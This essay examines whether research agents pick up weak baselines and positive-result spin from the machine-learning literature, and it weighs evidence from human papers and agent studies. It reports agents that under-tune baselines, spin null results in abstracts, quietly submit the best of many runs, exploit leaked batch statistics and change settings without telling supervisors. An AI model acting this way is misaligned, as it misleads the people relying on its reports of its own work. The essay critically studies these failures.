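# Do language models inherit weak baselines and positive-result bias from the machine-learning literature?

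## The habits in question and how a model could acquire them

A machine-learning paper usually proposes a method and supports it by showing that it scores higher than an existing or simpler method, called the *baseline*, on the same test. In the last few years, language models have begun to run such comparisons and write the papers that report them. These models learned what a paper looks like from the published literature, where weak baselines are common and reports of failure are rare. Several writers have concluded that the models picked up those faults along with the format. That may be right, but at least three other things would produce the same faults in a model's work, so judging the claim requires distinguishing among the possible causes.

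Suppose someone asks an agent for a better way to train a small image classifier. The agent invents a method, runs it under twenty different settings and keeps the best run, which classifies 91.8% of the test images correctly. It runs the standard method once, with the software library's default settings, and gets 91.1%. In the abstract of its paper, it reports a gain of 0.7 points. The numbers are real and the code works, but the reader learns almost nothing about the new method, because the best of twenty runs tends to beat a single run even when the two methods are equally good.

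The case is invented, but its elements are common. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve 20 published baselines from the sciences, and at least one agent succeeded on each. Their most frequent move was to adjust hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a researcher fixes before training starts. This accounted for 56% of moves for Claude Opus, 48% for Gemini and 44% for Codex. Much of the gain therefore came from tuning that the original researchers could have done too. There is less to gain where people have already tuned the baseline. For *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), engineers spent four engineer-weeks tuning a baseline by hand, and an agent that could edit only hyperparameters and architecture stalled at 0.98 times the baseline's score. A larger system, with several agents free to rewrite the code, reached 1.82 times, so the baseline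 could be beaten by other means. The two studies differ in task and model, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

### Three habits

*Tuning* means trying different settings of a method and keeping the best. A *weak baseline* is one that is poorly tuned, badly implemented, outdated, or chosen in place of a stronger available one. This definition covers two distinct habits, and a third habit concerns only wording.

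The agent above under-tuned its baseline. It picked a sensible rival but put too little work into it. Researchers can avoid this by treating the baseline and the new method equally. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rewrite the training code of existing repositories, does this strictly. It runs the original code on the same hardware as the agent's version, for the same twelve hours and under the same evaluator, so that only the source code differs. The tuning is still not quite equal, because the original code runs with its existing settings, while the agent may have revised its own.

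Leaving out a simple comparison is a different fault, and more tuning does not fix it. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) list three comparisons that should accompany a new deep-learning method. Ablations remove one component at a time to see whether each helps. Simple baselines show whether a simpler kind of model does as well. State-of-the-art comparisons test the method against existing models of similar complexity. An agent that skips the simple baseline could spend a week tuning the leading neural network, beat it fairly, and still not know that linear regression outperforms both.

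*Positive framing* is wording in the write-up that presents a null or negative result as a gain. A *null result* is an experiment that does not show the hoped-for effect or improvement. Medical researchers call positive framing "spin", and *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) examines whether language models are misled by it when they read medical papers.

Good baselines do not prevent positive framing. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a coding agent choose a question, run the study and write the paper, and published all five runs. In one, the agent tested whether satellite embeddings (numerical summaries that a model computes from satellite images) help match wetlands with similar water regimes. It compared them with a strong baseline of terrain, surface-water and drainage data, and planned a control with shuffled embeddings. The shuffled embeddings changed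 the result as much as the real ones did. The agent still presented the improvement in the draft's abstract, ignoring a rule for qualifying the claim that it had written before seeing the results. After a reviewing model from another company flagged this, the agent rewrote the finding as not established. Its instructions from the start were to submit negative results as they were.

Agents can also err in the other direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of unpublished conference submissions and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Some collaborators complained that an agent had settled too early on a negative result. One human reviewer called the agents' prose "dense and heavily hedged", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. He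 also thought the results came from choices made after the fact, so cautious wording can accompany a selective analysis.

None of the three habits requires an intention to deceive. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's own files, attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) finds over-reading earlier in the process, when agents judge their own experiments. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements beat the run's best result so far. On chip-design tasks the figure was 29%. Agents in the speed contest went on to build on 91% of their supposed improvements, but only 20% of the experiments they read as no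 improvement, which suggests that they believed their verdicts. The chip-design runs show no such difference (52% against 60%), so the evidence that the errors were sincere comes from only one task.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of the practice, which rules out simple oversight but does not establish that they planned to mislead.

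### Where a habit could come in

A *research agent* is a language model that uses tools to plan, run and write up experiments. Developers make the model in two stages, and then someone builds a program around it.

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a large body of text, including research papers. The resulting *base model* continues a document the way such documents tend to continue. If most methods papers compare their method with a single untuned baseline and announce success after the results table, a base model will tend to do the same. The *imitation explanation* is the claim that a model has a habit because that habit is common in its training text.

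Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, offers the most explicit form of this argument. It starts from a quantity called the null result gap:

Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

Both probabilities concern published hypotheses. For psychology, Chauhan puts them at roughly 0.92 and 0.36, so Δ is 0.56, and argues that an AI scientist trained on such a record "inherits a distorted prior" about how often hypotheses survive testing. Δ is a rough estimate about a literature, not a measurement of any model. Chauhan adds that retrieval, writing and automated review could together amplify the distortion 2.18 times, but this is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), which Chauhan presents as first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system.

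*Post-training* is all later training, on example answers, human preferences or rewards. Example answers can carry a habit much as papers can, if the people or models that wrote them had it. Preferences could also carry it if raters prefer confident abstracts to deflating ones. Rewards can produce a habit even if the model has never seen it in anyone else's work. An *outcome-based reward* is a training signal that depends on the result and not on how the model reached it. If the result is a margin over a baseline, a model can widen the margin by improving its method or by neglecting the baseline, and neglecting the baseline takes less work. The *reward explanation* is the claim that a habit comes from training that rewarded apparent improvement.

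Whether a reward encourages weak baselines depends on what it scores. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the London laboratory Inherent used reinforcement learning to train its agent Faraday to reconstruct experiments from published papers, with criteria ranging from the quality of the experimental design to agreement with the original paper's conclusions. Rewarding good design could train the model not to use weak baselines, but rewarding agreement could reinforce them wherever the original conclusion rested on one. The model could then acquire the literature's faults through its reward as well as through imitation.

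The *scaffold* is the program around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and rules for choosing among runs. It can be very plain. Fujimura's consisted of an off-the-shelf coding agent, an instruction document of about 7,300 words and two further sets of instructions, one for forming the question and one for reviewing the draft. Yet a prompt that asks for "a method that beats the baseline" has already named the acceptable answer, and a prompt can equally push the other way. The written rules in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) give every candidate the same training-time allowance, require a hand-designed comparator whose budget and settings are frozen before the search begins, and keep failed runs in the final tally. (Freezing the comparator prevents anyone from weakening it later. It does not make it strong.)

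Scaffolds also select results through *run-time selection*, which means choosing among finished runs by their scores without changing the model. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and found no evidence that either deliberately misused metrics. However, both chose which experiments to report using an internal score that had access to test-set results, and both favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when their training or validation results were weak. The paper calls this an internal reward mechanism, but it does not support the reward explanation, because it does not train the model and would produce the same bias even if the model itself had none. Selecting by score can also raise the share of runs that break the rules. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026),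 a study of repeated runs by coding agents, found that the highest scores came disproportionately from noncompliant runs.

The remaining possible cause, which isn't tied to any single stage, is that the agent may lack the skill or the compute to do better. *EXP-Bench* (2025) analyzed failed agent experiments and found wrongly interpreted conclusions at a prevalence of about 20%. *InnovatorBench* reports impatience, poor resource management and too much reliance on templates. An impatient agent will under-tune whatever it isn't focusing on, which in a paper about a new method is usually the baseline. Tuning the baseline as thoroughly as the new method also roughly doubles the compute needed for tuning. But limited resources can't be the full explanation, since R&D World notes that neither agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used even half of its $3,000 budget.

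For simple baselines there is direct evidence about skill. Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from articles in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals and had the model Claude Opus 5 write a reasonable baseline for each, without a graphics processor and with a 30-minute limit on running the script. They scored each attempt by the share of the published method's advantage that it recovered:

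strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

The trivial score is what a rule such as "always predict the average" would get. The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning method. In most cases the task documentation included the published score, so the model often had access to its target. Even so, a current model can evidently build a good simple baseline when asked to. These results don't show whether it would also build one when asked to propose something new.

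### What "inherit" has to mean

Writers on research agents use the word "inherit" loosely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agent failures that "inherit a longer human-science context", which amounts to saying that people made similar mistakes first. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, asserts that models inherit the literature's positive bias but concedes that the paper contains no empirical validation. A claim of inheritance is testable only if it means that the habit would change if the training text changed and everything else stayed the same.

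In symbols, let H(T, P, S) be how often an agent shows a habit when its model has learned from text T, gone through post-training P and run inside scaffold S, with the model's size and its compute held constant. Let T′ be the same text with the habit made rarer in it. The model inherited the habit from its text, at least in part, if

H(T, P, S) > H(T′, P, S).

A resemblance between agents and papers does not establish this inequality. Even if agents under-tuned their baselines exactly as often as human authors do, both might be doing so to save money.

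Changing what the model reads while it works does not help either. Chauhan's argument covers systems "trained on and grounded in" a skewed literature, which does not separate the text that shaped the model from the text that a search tool gives it later, which belongs to S. Lee proposes an experiment in which models forecast the outcomes of clinical trials with and without being shown records of earlier failures. The experiment would be useful, but it too varies S and leaves T unchanged. The inequality can also hold under one kind of post-training and fail under another, if later training removes what the model learned from the text. An answer therefore applies to a particular P and S, and a result for a base model may not carry over to the product that developers build from it.

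Another difficulty with T is that the literature containing the bad habits also contains the papers that attack them. Ellington and colleagues cite several, including one showing that one-layer linear models outperformed Transformers at long-term forecasting on nine datasets and another showing that simple heuristics could often beat six of seven reproducible neural recommendation systems. The survey of research agents adds work on data leakage across seventeen scientific fields and on unreported variance in reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to predict this literature has learned both how an author promotes a method and how a critic criticizes one, and it has probably learned to tell from the opening lines which to expect. It might skimp on the baseline when asked for a new method but tune the baseline carefully when asked to check somebody else's. Imitation could explain either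 behavior. Anyone who proposes the imitation explanation therefore has to state beforehand which part of the literature the model will imitate in which setting, because otherwise no result could count against the explanation.

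## How common weak baselines and missing null results are in human research

A model that had only learned to imitate published papers would neglect its baselines and leave out its failures about as often as human researchers do. To check this, we need the human rates, and the evidence for them is uneven. Some of it comes from careful counts in a few literatures, and the rest comes from re-runs of a handful of well-known methods in others.

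### Counting weak baselines in one subfield

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews neural networks that solve the partial differential equations of fluid mechanics, which describe how quantities such as flow speed change across space and time. Conventional programs, called numerical solvers, already solve these equations, but an accurate answer takes time. A network is useful if it gives a good enough answer faster, so the review covers articles that compare a network's speed, or a stand-in for speed, with a standard solver's.

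McGreivy and Hakim found 82 such articles, published up to April 2023. Of these, 76 (93%) claim that their method outperforms the standard solver, 4 claim that it does worse, and 2 report similar or mixed performance. The reviewers then graded the baselines of those 76 only. Sixty articles had a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed. The headline figure of 79% is therefore the share of claimed wins with a weak baseline (60 of 76), not the share of all 82 articles. It also doesn't cover all machine-learning papers on fluids, because the review left out articles that compared a network only with other networks or with nothing.

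To pass, an article had to follow two rules. The first was to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver runs faster but less accurately on a coarser grid, so timing a rough network against a solver on its most accurate setting means little. McGreivy and Hakim point out that such a comparison could make a method appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The second rule was to use a solver that is efficient for the equation being solved. Breaking the first rule amounts to tuning the baseline badly, and breaking the second means choosing the wrong baseline. The two reviewers passed articles they were unsure about, so by their criteria 79% is more likely too low than too high.

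The review also tested a stronger baseline for ten of the articles. In nine cases it was at least a hundred times faster than the original baseline, and in seven it beat the network. One method was reported as 24 times faster than its baseline but was 10 times slower than the stronger one. The advantage reported in the most cited article fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate of the rate across the field.

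McGreivy and Hakim think some of this is due to ignorance, because machine-learning researchers often lack the background to pick an efficient solver, and even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will do best on a given equation. But they attribute much of the problem, especially breaches of the first rule, to the many choices researchers make along the way, which tend to favor a positive result. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes switching to machine learning as a doctoral student in 2018 and finding that the methods he tried to build on performed much worse than advertised.

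### Re-running well-known methods

Machine-learning researchers have some excuse for choosing a poor solver in fluid mechanics, which is outside their field. The excuse doesn't apply to language modelling, recommendation or image retrieval, where the neglected baselines were mostly standard machine-learning methods.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for recurrent networks, the usual language models of the time. The LSTM dated from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) and a design found by automated search (NAS) were new and had better published scores. Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same automatic tuner and the same size limits until the tuner seemed to have converged, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The table gives perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus. Perplexity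 measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Design | Best earlier score at a similar size | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

With tuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1.0 is large enough to trust. The LSTM also came first on a second, larger corpus, while on a third the designs nearly tied. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the RHN by only 3.2, which Melis and colleagues think is probably because the RHN's developers had already tuned it more. They regard this as almost unavoidable, because developers must run a new method many times to get it to work, and each run gives it a little tuning that the baseline never receives. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a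 well-tuned plain LSTM could beat more elaborate designs.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 relevant papers that proposed neural networks for recommender systems. They could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. They ran these networks with the settings reported as best in the original papers and compared them with simple baselines, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, trying 35 settings for each baseline. Six of the seven networks often did worse than a simple baseline. The seventh beat the simple baselines but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

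One of the losing papers did not report how its baselines were tuned. On one of its three datasets, the best method was to recommend the most popular items to everybody. This put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, against 42% for the network. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the count in a follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

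Weak baselines also spread when researchers copy low scores from earlier papers. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Many papers in this area claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low scores for older methods to a 2016 paper. The 2016 implementation used only a small part of the information in each batch of images, and for one method it set a key parameter to 1 when the best value is nearer 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

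Musgrave and colleagues then tested 13 training objectives, including one that they also tested with a special rule for picking examples. They used the same network throughout, tuned each method automatically for 50 rounds on data kept apart from the test set, and then did 10 final runs. Accuracy was roughly flat across methods dating from 2006 to 2019. With four trained models pooled, the contrastive loss had the highest top-match accuracy on the bird dataset (68.1%). The best newer method beat it by three to four points on the other two datasets, so there had been some progress, but far less than the papers claimed.

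Critics tend to re-run methods they already suspect, so averaging these studies wouldn't show how common weak baselines are in machine learning. The tasks Ellington and colleagues took from science journals are less hand-picked, and simple baselines were competitive on a third of them.

### Recent examples

Papers still use weak baselines despite years of published criticism. An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and a series of papers have claimed that new optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of these papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing just one of those settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million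 parameters, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers for six combinations of model size and amount of data, adjusting one setting at a time until nothing improved. None of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, where they extrapolated the settings from smaller models, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. The better new optimizers still beat AdamW, but by much less than their inventors claimed.

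The study also shows why comparing optimizers at identical settings can be unfair. The best value for weight decay, which pulls a model's weights toward zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, so using one optimizer's best value for both puts the other at a disadvantage. Even careful re-evaluations can still disagree. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizer Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse and attributed the disagreement largely to how much text each study processed per training step.

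In reinforcement learning for language models, the baseline is often the same model before the extra training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven reinforcement learning papers that had drawn wide attention on social media. They compared the reported starting scores with those published by the developer of the Qwen models and with the standardized measurements in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In most of the papers, the reported starting score was so far below these that the size of the improvement is unclear. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly.

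The likely causes are an unsuitable prompt, a limit on answer length, the wrong sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), or a program that fails to recognise correct answers. One of the seven papers reported that training with random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points when correct answers were rewarded. If the extra training mostly teaches a model to write its answers in the format the grader requires, a better prompt might have achieved the same gain.

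Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-running the models. Some of the official scores came from prompts containing worked examples, which the trained models may not have had. They concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. Because the seven papers were picked for their popularity, they show that the problem persists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

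### Missing null results

McGreivy and Hakim also measured how often abstracts mention negative results. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for solving partial differential equations, they found 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results.

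The methods might simply work that well. To test this, McGreivy and Hakim looked at physics-informed neural networks, which specialists already know are slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. If researchers reported speed regardless of the outcome, they would report it about as often for these networks as for other methods. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 (80%) gave the speed comparison in the abstract. Of 60 randomly chosen articles on physics-informed networks, 5 (8%) did, and only 7 gave it anywhere in the article. Attributing this gap to concealment assumes that researchers using these networks knew they were slower. Some may also have cared less about speed, so concealment may not explain the whole gap.

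*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) provides a much larger count, from political science. It used language models, checked against expert coders, to extract the main findings of 101,475 articles from 156 journals. Of the articles that use statistical methods, fewer than 2% have an abstract that reports only null findings, and over 90% highlight at least one statistically significant result. Most tests in the discipline have too little data to detect the effects being studied, so null results should be common. Briggs and colleagues estimate that significant results are between ten and a hundred times more likely to be published than null results. Like the count of 232, this one covers abstracts, so a paper may still report null results in its body.

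The two counts used different coding rules, so they are only roughly comparable. Finding none in 232 abstracts is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, so machine learning for these equations is not clearly worse than political science. This is also only one subfield, and McGreivy and Hakim say they do not know whether closely related subfields have the same problem.

Neither count shows whether authors drop null results or journals reject them. Two earlier studies suggest that much of this filtering happens before submission. Lee cites Franco and colleagues (2014), who followed a set of publicly funded social-science experiments and found that about two-thirds of the null results had never been written up. Briggs and colleagues cite a study of confidential journal submissions, in which the first drafts already showed signs of selective analysis and peer review changed little.

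The best evidence that incentives matter comes from registered reports, for which reviewers judge the question and the planned analysis before anyone collects data, and the journal then guarantees publication whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports with ordinary papers in psychology. According to Lee, 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Both groups of researchers worked in the same discipline and had presumably read much the same literature. For the registered reports, however, a null result could no longer prevent publication, and the fixed plan left less room to search for a positive one.

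The guarantee may not have caused the whole 52-point difference, because researchers choose the format and may prefer it for ideas they doubt or for repeating other people's experiments. Committing to a plan without the guarantee seems to have a much smaller effect. Briggs and colleagues found that studies with publicly registered plans reported null results only modestly more often. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine-learning journals and conferences accept registered reports, which would allow the same comparison in that field.

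The registered reports may be a fairer human benchmark for research agents than ordinary papers, because people drop their failed projects before publishing. If someone gives an agent 50 tasks and keeps all 50 write-ups, a 90% success rate would be far more suspicious than the same rate among published papers. The 44% figure comes from psychology, though, and the right number for machine learning could be quite different.

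### What a model can learn from this record

Suppose that a share *w* of the ideas researchers try really work, and that a success is *r* times as likely to reach print as a failure. The share of successes among published results is then

published share = *rw* / (*rw* + 1 − *w*).

If half of all ideas work and successes are 19 times as likely to appear, 95% of published results are successes. If only 16% of ideas work and successes are 100 times as likely to appear, the share is still 95%. A model that learned only from published results could not distinguish these two cases. Briggs and colleagues draw a similar lesson from formal work on publication bias, which shows that, because of selection, the published record can reveal only limited features of the underlying process. Estimating Chauhan's null result gap therefore requires evidence from outside that record, such as replications.

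Some of these habits are also easier for readers to see than others. The results table shows the choice of baseline, and McGreivy and Hakim could grade most of these choices by reading the articles. Three of the articles they reviewed used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix. Tuning effort is harder to see because authors often say little about how they set up their baselines. Papers leave out almost all discarded runs. Some of the missing information appears in material published alongside papers. Wen and colleagues released the records of their training runs, and Musgrave and colleagues found, in the code for a 2019 paper, a trick worth two points of accuracy that the paper never mentions. Training on code and experiment logs will therefore expose a model to a little of what papers leave out.

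If models imitate papers, the imitation should therefore be strongest in the choice of baseline and the tone of the abstract, because papers contain many examples of both. Imitation less obviously explains why an agent would run twenty variants and report one, because papers seldom describe anyone doing that. But imitation could still lead to this indirectly, since an agent that has learned to expect a positive result in a results section might search its own runs for one.

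## Checking whether an agent gave its baseline a fair test

Papers by human researchers leave out most of the runs behind them, but an agent works through software that can save every run. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, recommend that anyone who publishes an agent's paper also publish the prompts, the changes to code and settings, the reasons for each decision and the abandoned runs. With those records, a reader could compare how much work went into the baseline and the new method.

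The scaffold should write the log, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Beel and colleagues read seven papers by an early research agent and found incorrect or invented numbers in four, including discrepancies in the settings. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had one agent judge experiments that another had run. The judge overlooked obvious failures, which they traced to its reading the other agent's reports instead of the raw output.

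### What to record

Consider again the invented agent that ran its new image classifier under twenty settings and the standard method once. A useful record of that comparison would look like this:

| | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried, including abandoned ones | 20 | 1 |
| Compute (hours on a graphics processor) | 40 | 2 |
| Source of the code | the agent wrote it | standard library |
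| Source of the final settings | best of 20 on validation data | library defaults |
| Agreement with a published score | no published score exists | not checked |

Two methods can be tuned over the same number of settings but get very different amounts of compute. If a linear model trains in a minute and a neural network in a day, equal compute lets the linear model try over a thousand settings for each one the network tries, while equal numbers of settings give the linear model a tiny fraction of the network's compute. Neither rule is always right, so the record should include both the number of settings and the compute.

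The source of the code matters because a baseline's developers may have already tuned it. One run of a published method with its developers' settings may be a strong baseline, but one run with library defaults often isn't. A baseline that the agent has rewritten deserves more suspicion, because a small mistake in the rewrite can make a method much less accurate. One of Trehan and Chopra's agents, for example, rewrote a TensorFlow baseline in PyTorch, a different programming framework. Comparing the rewritten version's score with the published one is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

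The record should also list the obvious competing methods that the agent left out. The agent's own related-work section is a good place to find them, since citing a method shows that the agent had come across it. The list should include at least one simple model, even if the agent cites none.

### The arithmetic of unequal tuning

Suppose the new method and the baseline are equally good. For each of them, scores across settings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of *n* settings then averages

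70 + 2 × *e*(*n*),

where *e*(*n*) is the average size of the largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one draw this is 0, for five it is 1.16 and for twenty it is 1.87. The best of 20 settings therefore averages about 73.7. If the agent gives the new method 20 settings, its apparent gain depends on how many the baseline gets:

| Settings tried for the baseline | Baseline's average best score | Apparent gain of the new method |
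|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 73.7 | 0 |

A worthless method appears to gain 3.7 points when the baseline is run with a single default setting. Trying five settings for the baseline removes more than 60% of that false gain, so even modest tuning makes the comparison much more informative.

If the scores for all the settings are random draws from the same distribution, each setting is equally likely to be the best. A method tried with 20 settings will then appear to beat a baseline tried with only one setting in 20 cases out of 21, or 95% of the time. If the baseline is tried with five settings, the method wins 20 times in 25, or 80%. These odds hold even if the scores don't follow a normal distribution.

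Library developers usually pick sensible defaults rather than drawing them at random, and a default that scores 72 would cut the false gain from 3.7 points to 1.7. But a default can also be worse than average for a particular problem, as the GPT-3 recipe for AdamW seems to have been for small models. The false gain also depends on the spread of scores, and would shrink to less than 0.4 points if the standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 2.

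An auditor can estimate this spread from the log. Suppose the invented agent's twenty runs had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Picking the best of them would add about 0.75 points on average, enough to explain the 0.7-point gain reported in the abstract. This is only a rough check, because an agent that learns from each run doesn't draw its settings independently.

The calculation concerns settings rather than random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The advantage from a lucky seed disappears when someone repeats the run with new seeds, but the advantage from a good setting remains. The agent could run its best setting and the default baseline with ten seeds each and report 73.7 against 70.0 with narrow error bars. The difference would be statistically solid but would come entirely from tuning. To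 correct this, the agent would need to try more settings for the baseline, since running more seeds wouldn't help.

### Baselines that agents left out or broke

The evidence about real agents comes from a few small evaluations. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released the AI Scientist in 2024 as a system that automates the whole research process. Beel and colleagues tested it independently, with GPT-4o as the underlying model and a simple film-recommendation program as the starting point. They supplied two ideas and the system added ten. Coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments from running.

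One experiment that did run concerned cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's accuracy by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The standard version, k-fold, uses a fixed number of repetitions, while the newer e-fold is meant to save energy by using fewer, so it can at best match k-fold. The AI Scientist never re-ran k-fold, and its results made e-fold appear better, which Beel and colleagues point out is impossible. The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven finished papers but caught none of their most serious faults.

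The same experiment also mishandled the new method, because the system meant to test four values of *e* but left it at 2 throughout. Errors in both methods probably reflect a lack of skill rather than a habit of neglecting baselines. Errors mainly in the baseline would be evidence of such a habit.

Trehan and Chopra's four attempts raise the same difficulty. They built a system of six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro and used Claude Code, a coding agent, to run the experiments and write the papers. Three attempts failed before producing a paper. One of these aimed to improve Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its environment and keeps gathering new experience as it trains. The system's plan relied on a fixed set of stored images, which Dreamer can't use that way. The coding agent then implemented the Dreamer baseline incorrectly and kept simplifying the experiment instead of finding the cause.

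The coding agent also often made up its own baseline settings instead of using those in the plan, so the people supervising it could no longer tell what conditions an experiment had used. Once, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95% below established benchmarks. A comparison with such a baseline is meaningless, and checking its score against a published one would have exposed the problem at once.

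But the coding agent also simplified new methods. In another attempt, training hit time limits after only 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the planned method with a much simpler one. That attempt used a single seed. Trehan and Chopra describe a general tendency to switch to something easier when the work gets difficult, and nothing in their account suggests that this affected baselines more than new methods.

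They also found that the coding agent kept returning to what was common in its training data. When told to search for the newest version of a software library for the card game Hanabi, it skipped the search and installed an old one. It kept using an outdated command for a cloud-computing service even though its instructions contained the current documentation. After errors, it often attributed them to the library and went back to an older version.

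An agent with this tendency might well choose outdated baselines, which would be a form of imitation. But Trehan and Chopra give examples about software and data formats, and they only presume that memorised patterns are the cause. They describe one badly chosen baseline, a model for discrete inputs on a task that needed continuous control, but they attribute that choice to a lack of domain knowledge.

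### Searching until the new method wins

An agent can also run the baseline correctly but then put all further effort into the new method. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, a student project at Beel's university, Papoyan repeated the test of the AI Scientist and obtained five papers from eight runs. Every experiment started from the same baseline program with fixed settings, including a learning rate of 0.005. In one paper, the system tried several strengths of a penalty that simplifies the model and reported that 0.1 worked best. Papoyan doesn't mention a similar search over the baseline's settings.

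The papers gave no reasons for their settings, and none of their experiments were repeated with a different seed. Some of the improvements may therefore be due to tuning or chance, and a reader can't tell which ones. Papoyan's project used the same model and dataset as Beel and colleagues, so it adds only a little to their evidence.

Jr. AI Scientist is designed to revise its own method repeatedly but never tunes the baseline. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave this agent a published paper and its code and asked it to improve on the paper's method. The agent implements an idea and revises it for up to 50 rounds, stopping as soon as a working version scores higher than the baseline. It then studies which parts of the winning version matter. The baseline does, however, start with the settings its developers published.

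Suppose that the agent's revisions have no real merit and that their scores, as in the earlier example, average 70 with a standard deviation of 2. If the baseline scores 70, at least one of 50 revisions will almost certainly beat it. If the baseline scores 74, which is roughly what a search over 25 to 30 settings would achieve, at least one revision will still beat it 68% of the time. If the baseline scores 76, the chance falls to about 7%. Jr. AI Scientist's revisions build on one another, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they show why a win after 50 attempts means little unless the baseline is well tuned.

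The search includes ideas as well as revisions. Miyai and colleagues generated about ten ideas for each baseline paper. They rejected some themselves, others failed to beat the baseline, and one succeeded. Counting only the settings for the successful idea would leave out most of this work.

Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems, rejected papers that Miyai and colleagues submitted from an earlier version of the system. The conference's AI reviewers praised the technical quality and the ablation studies but criticized the limited improvements over the baseline. Miyai and colleagues partly accept this criticism and suggest running more trials and searching more cleverly. More trials would also raise the best score of a worthless idea, so they would help only if the baseline received more trials as well.

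Sometimes the agent beat the baseline by using information it should not have had. One of its tasks was to detect images that belong to none of a set of known classes. The usual program for this task processes the known and unknown images in separate batches. The agent adjusted its scores using statistics from each batch. Since every batch contained only one kind of image, those statistics carried information about the right answer, which the baseline did not use. Mixing the two kinds of image within each batch would remove this unfair advantage. Miyai and colleagues often saw this kind of mistake on that task and expect it to persist as coding agents improve.

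### Missing rivals

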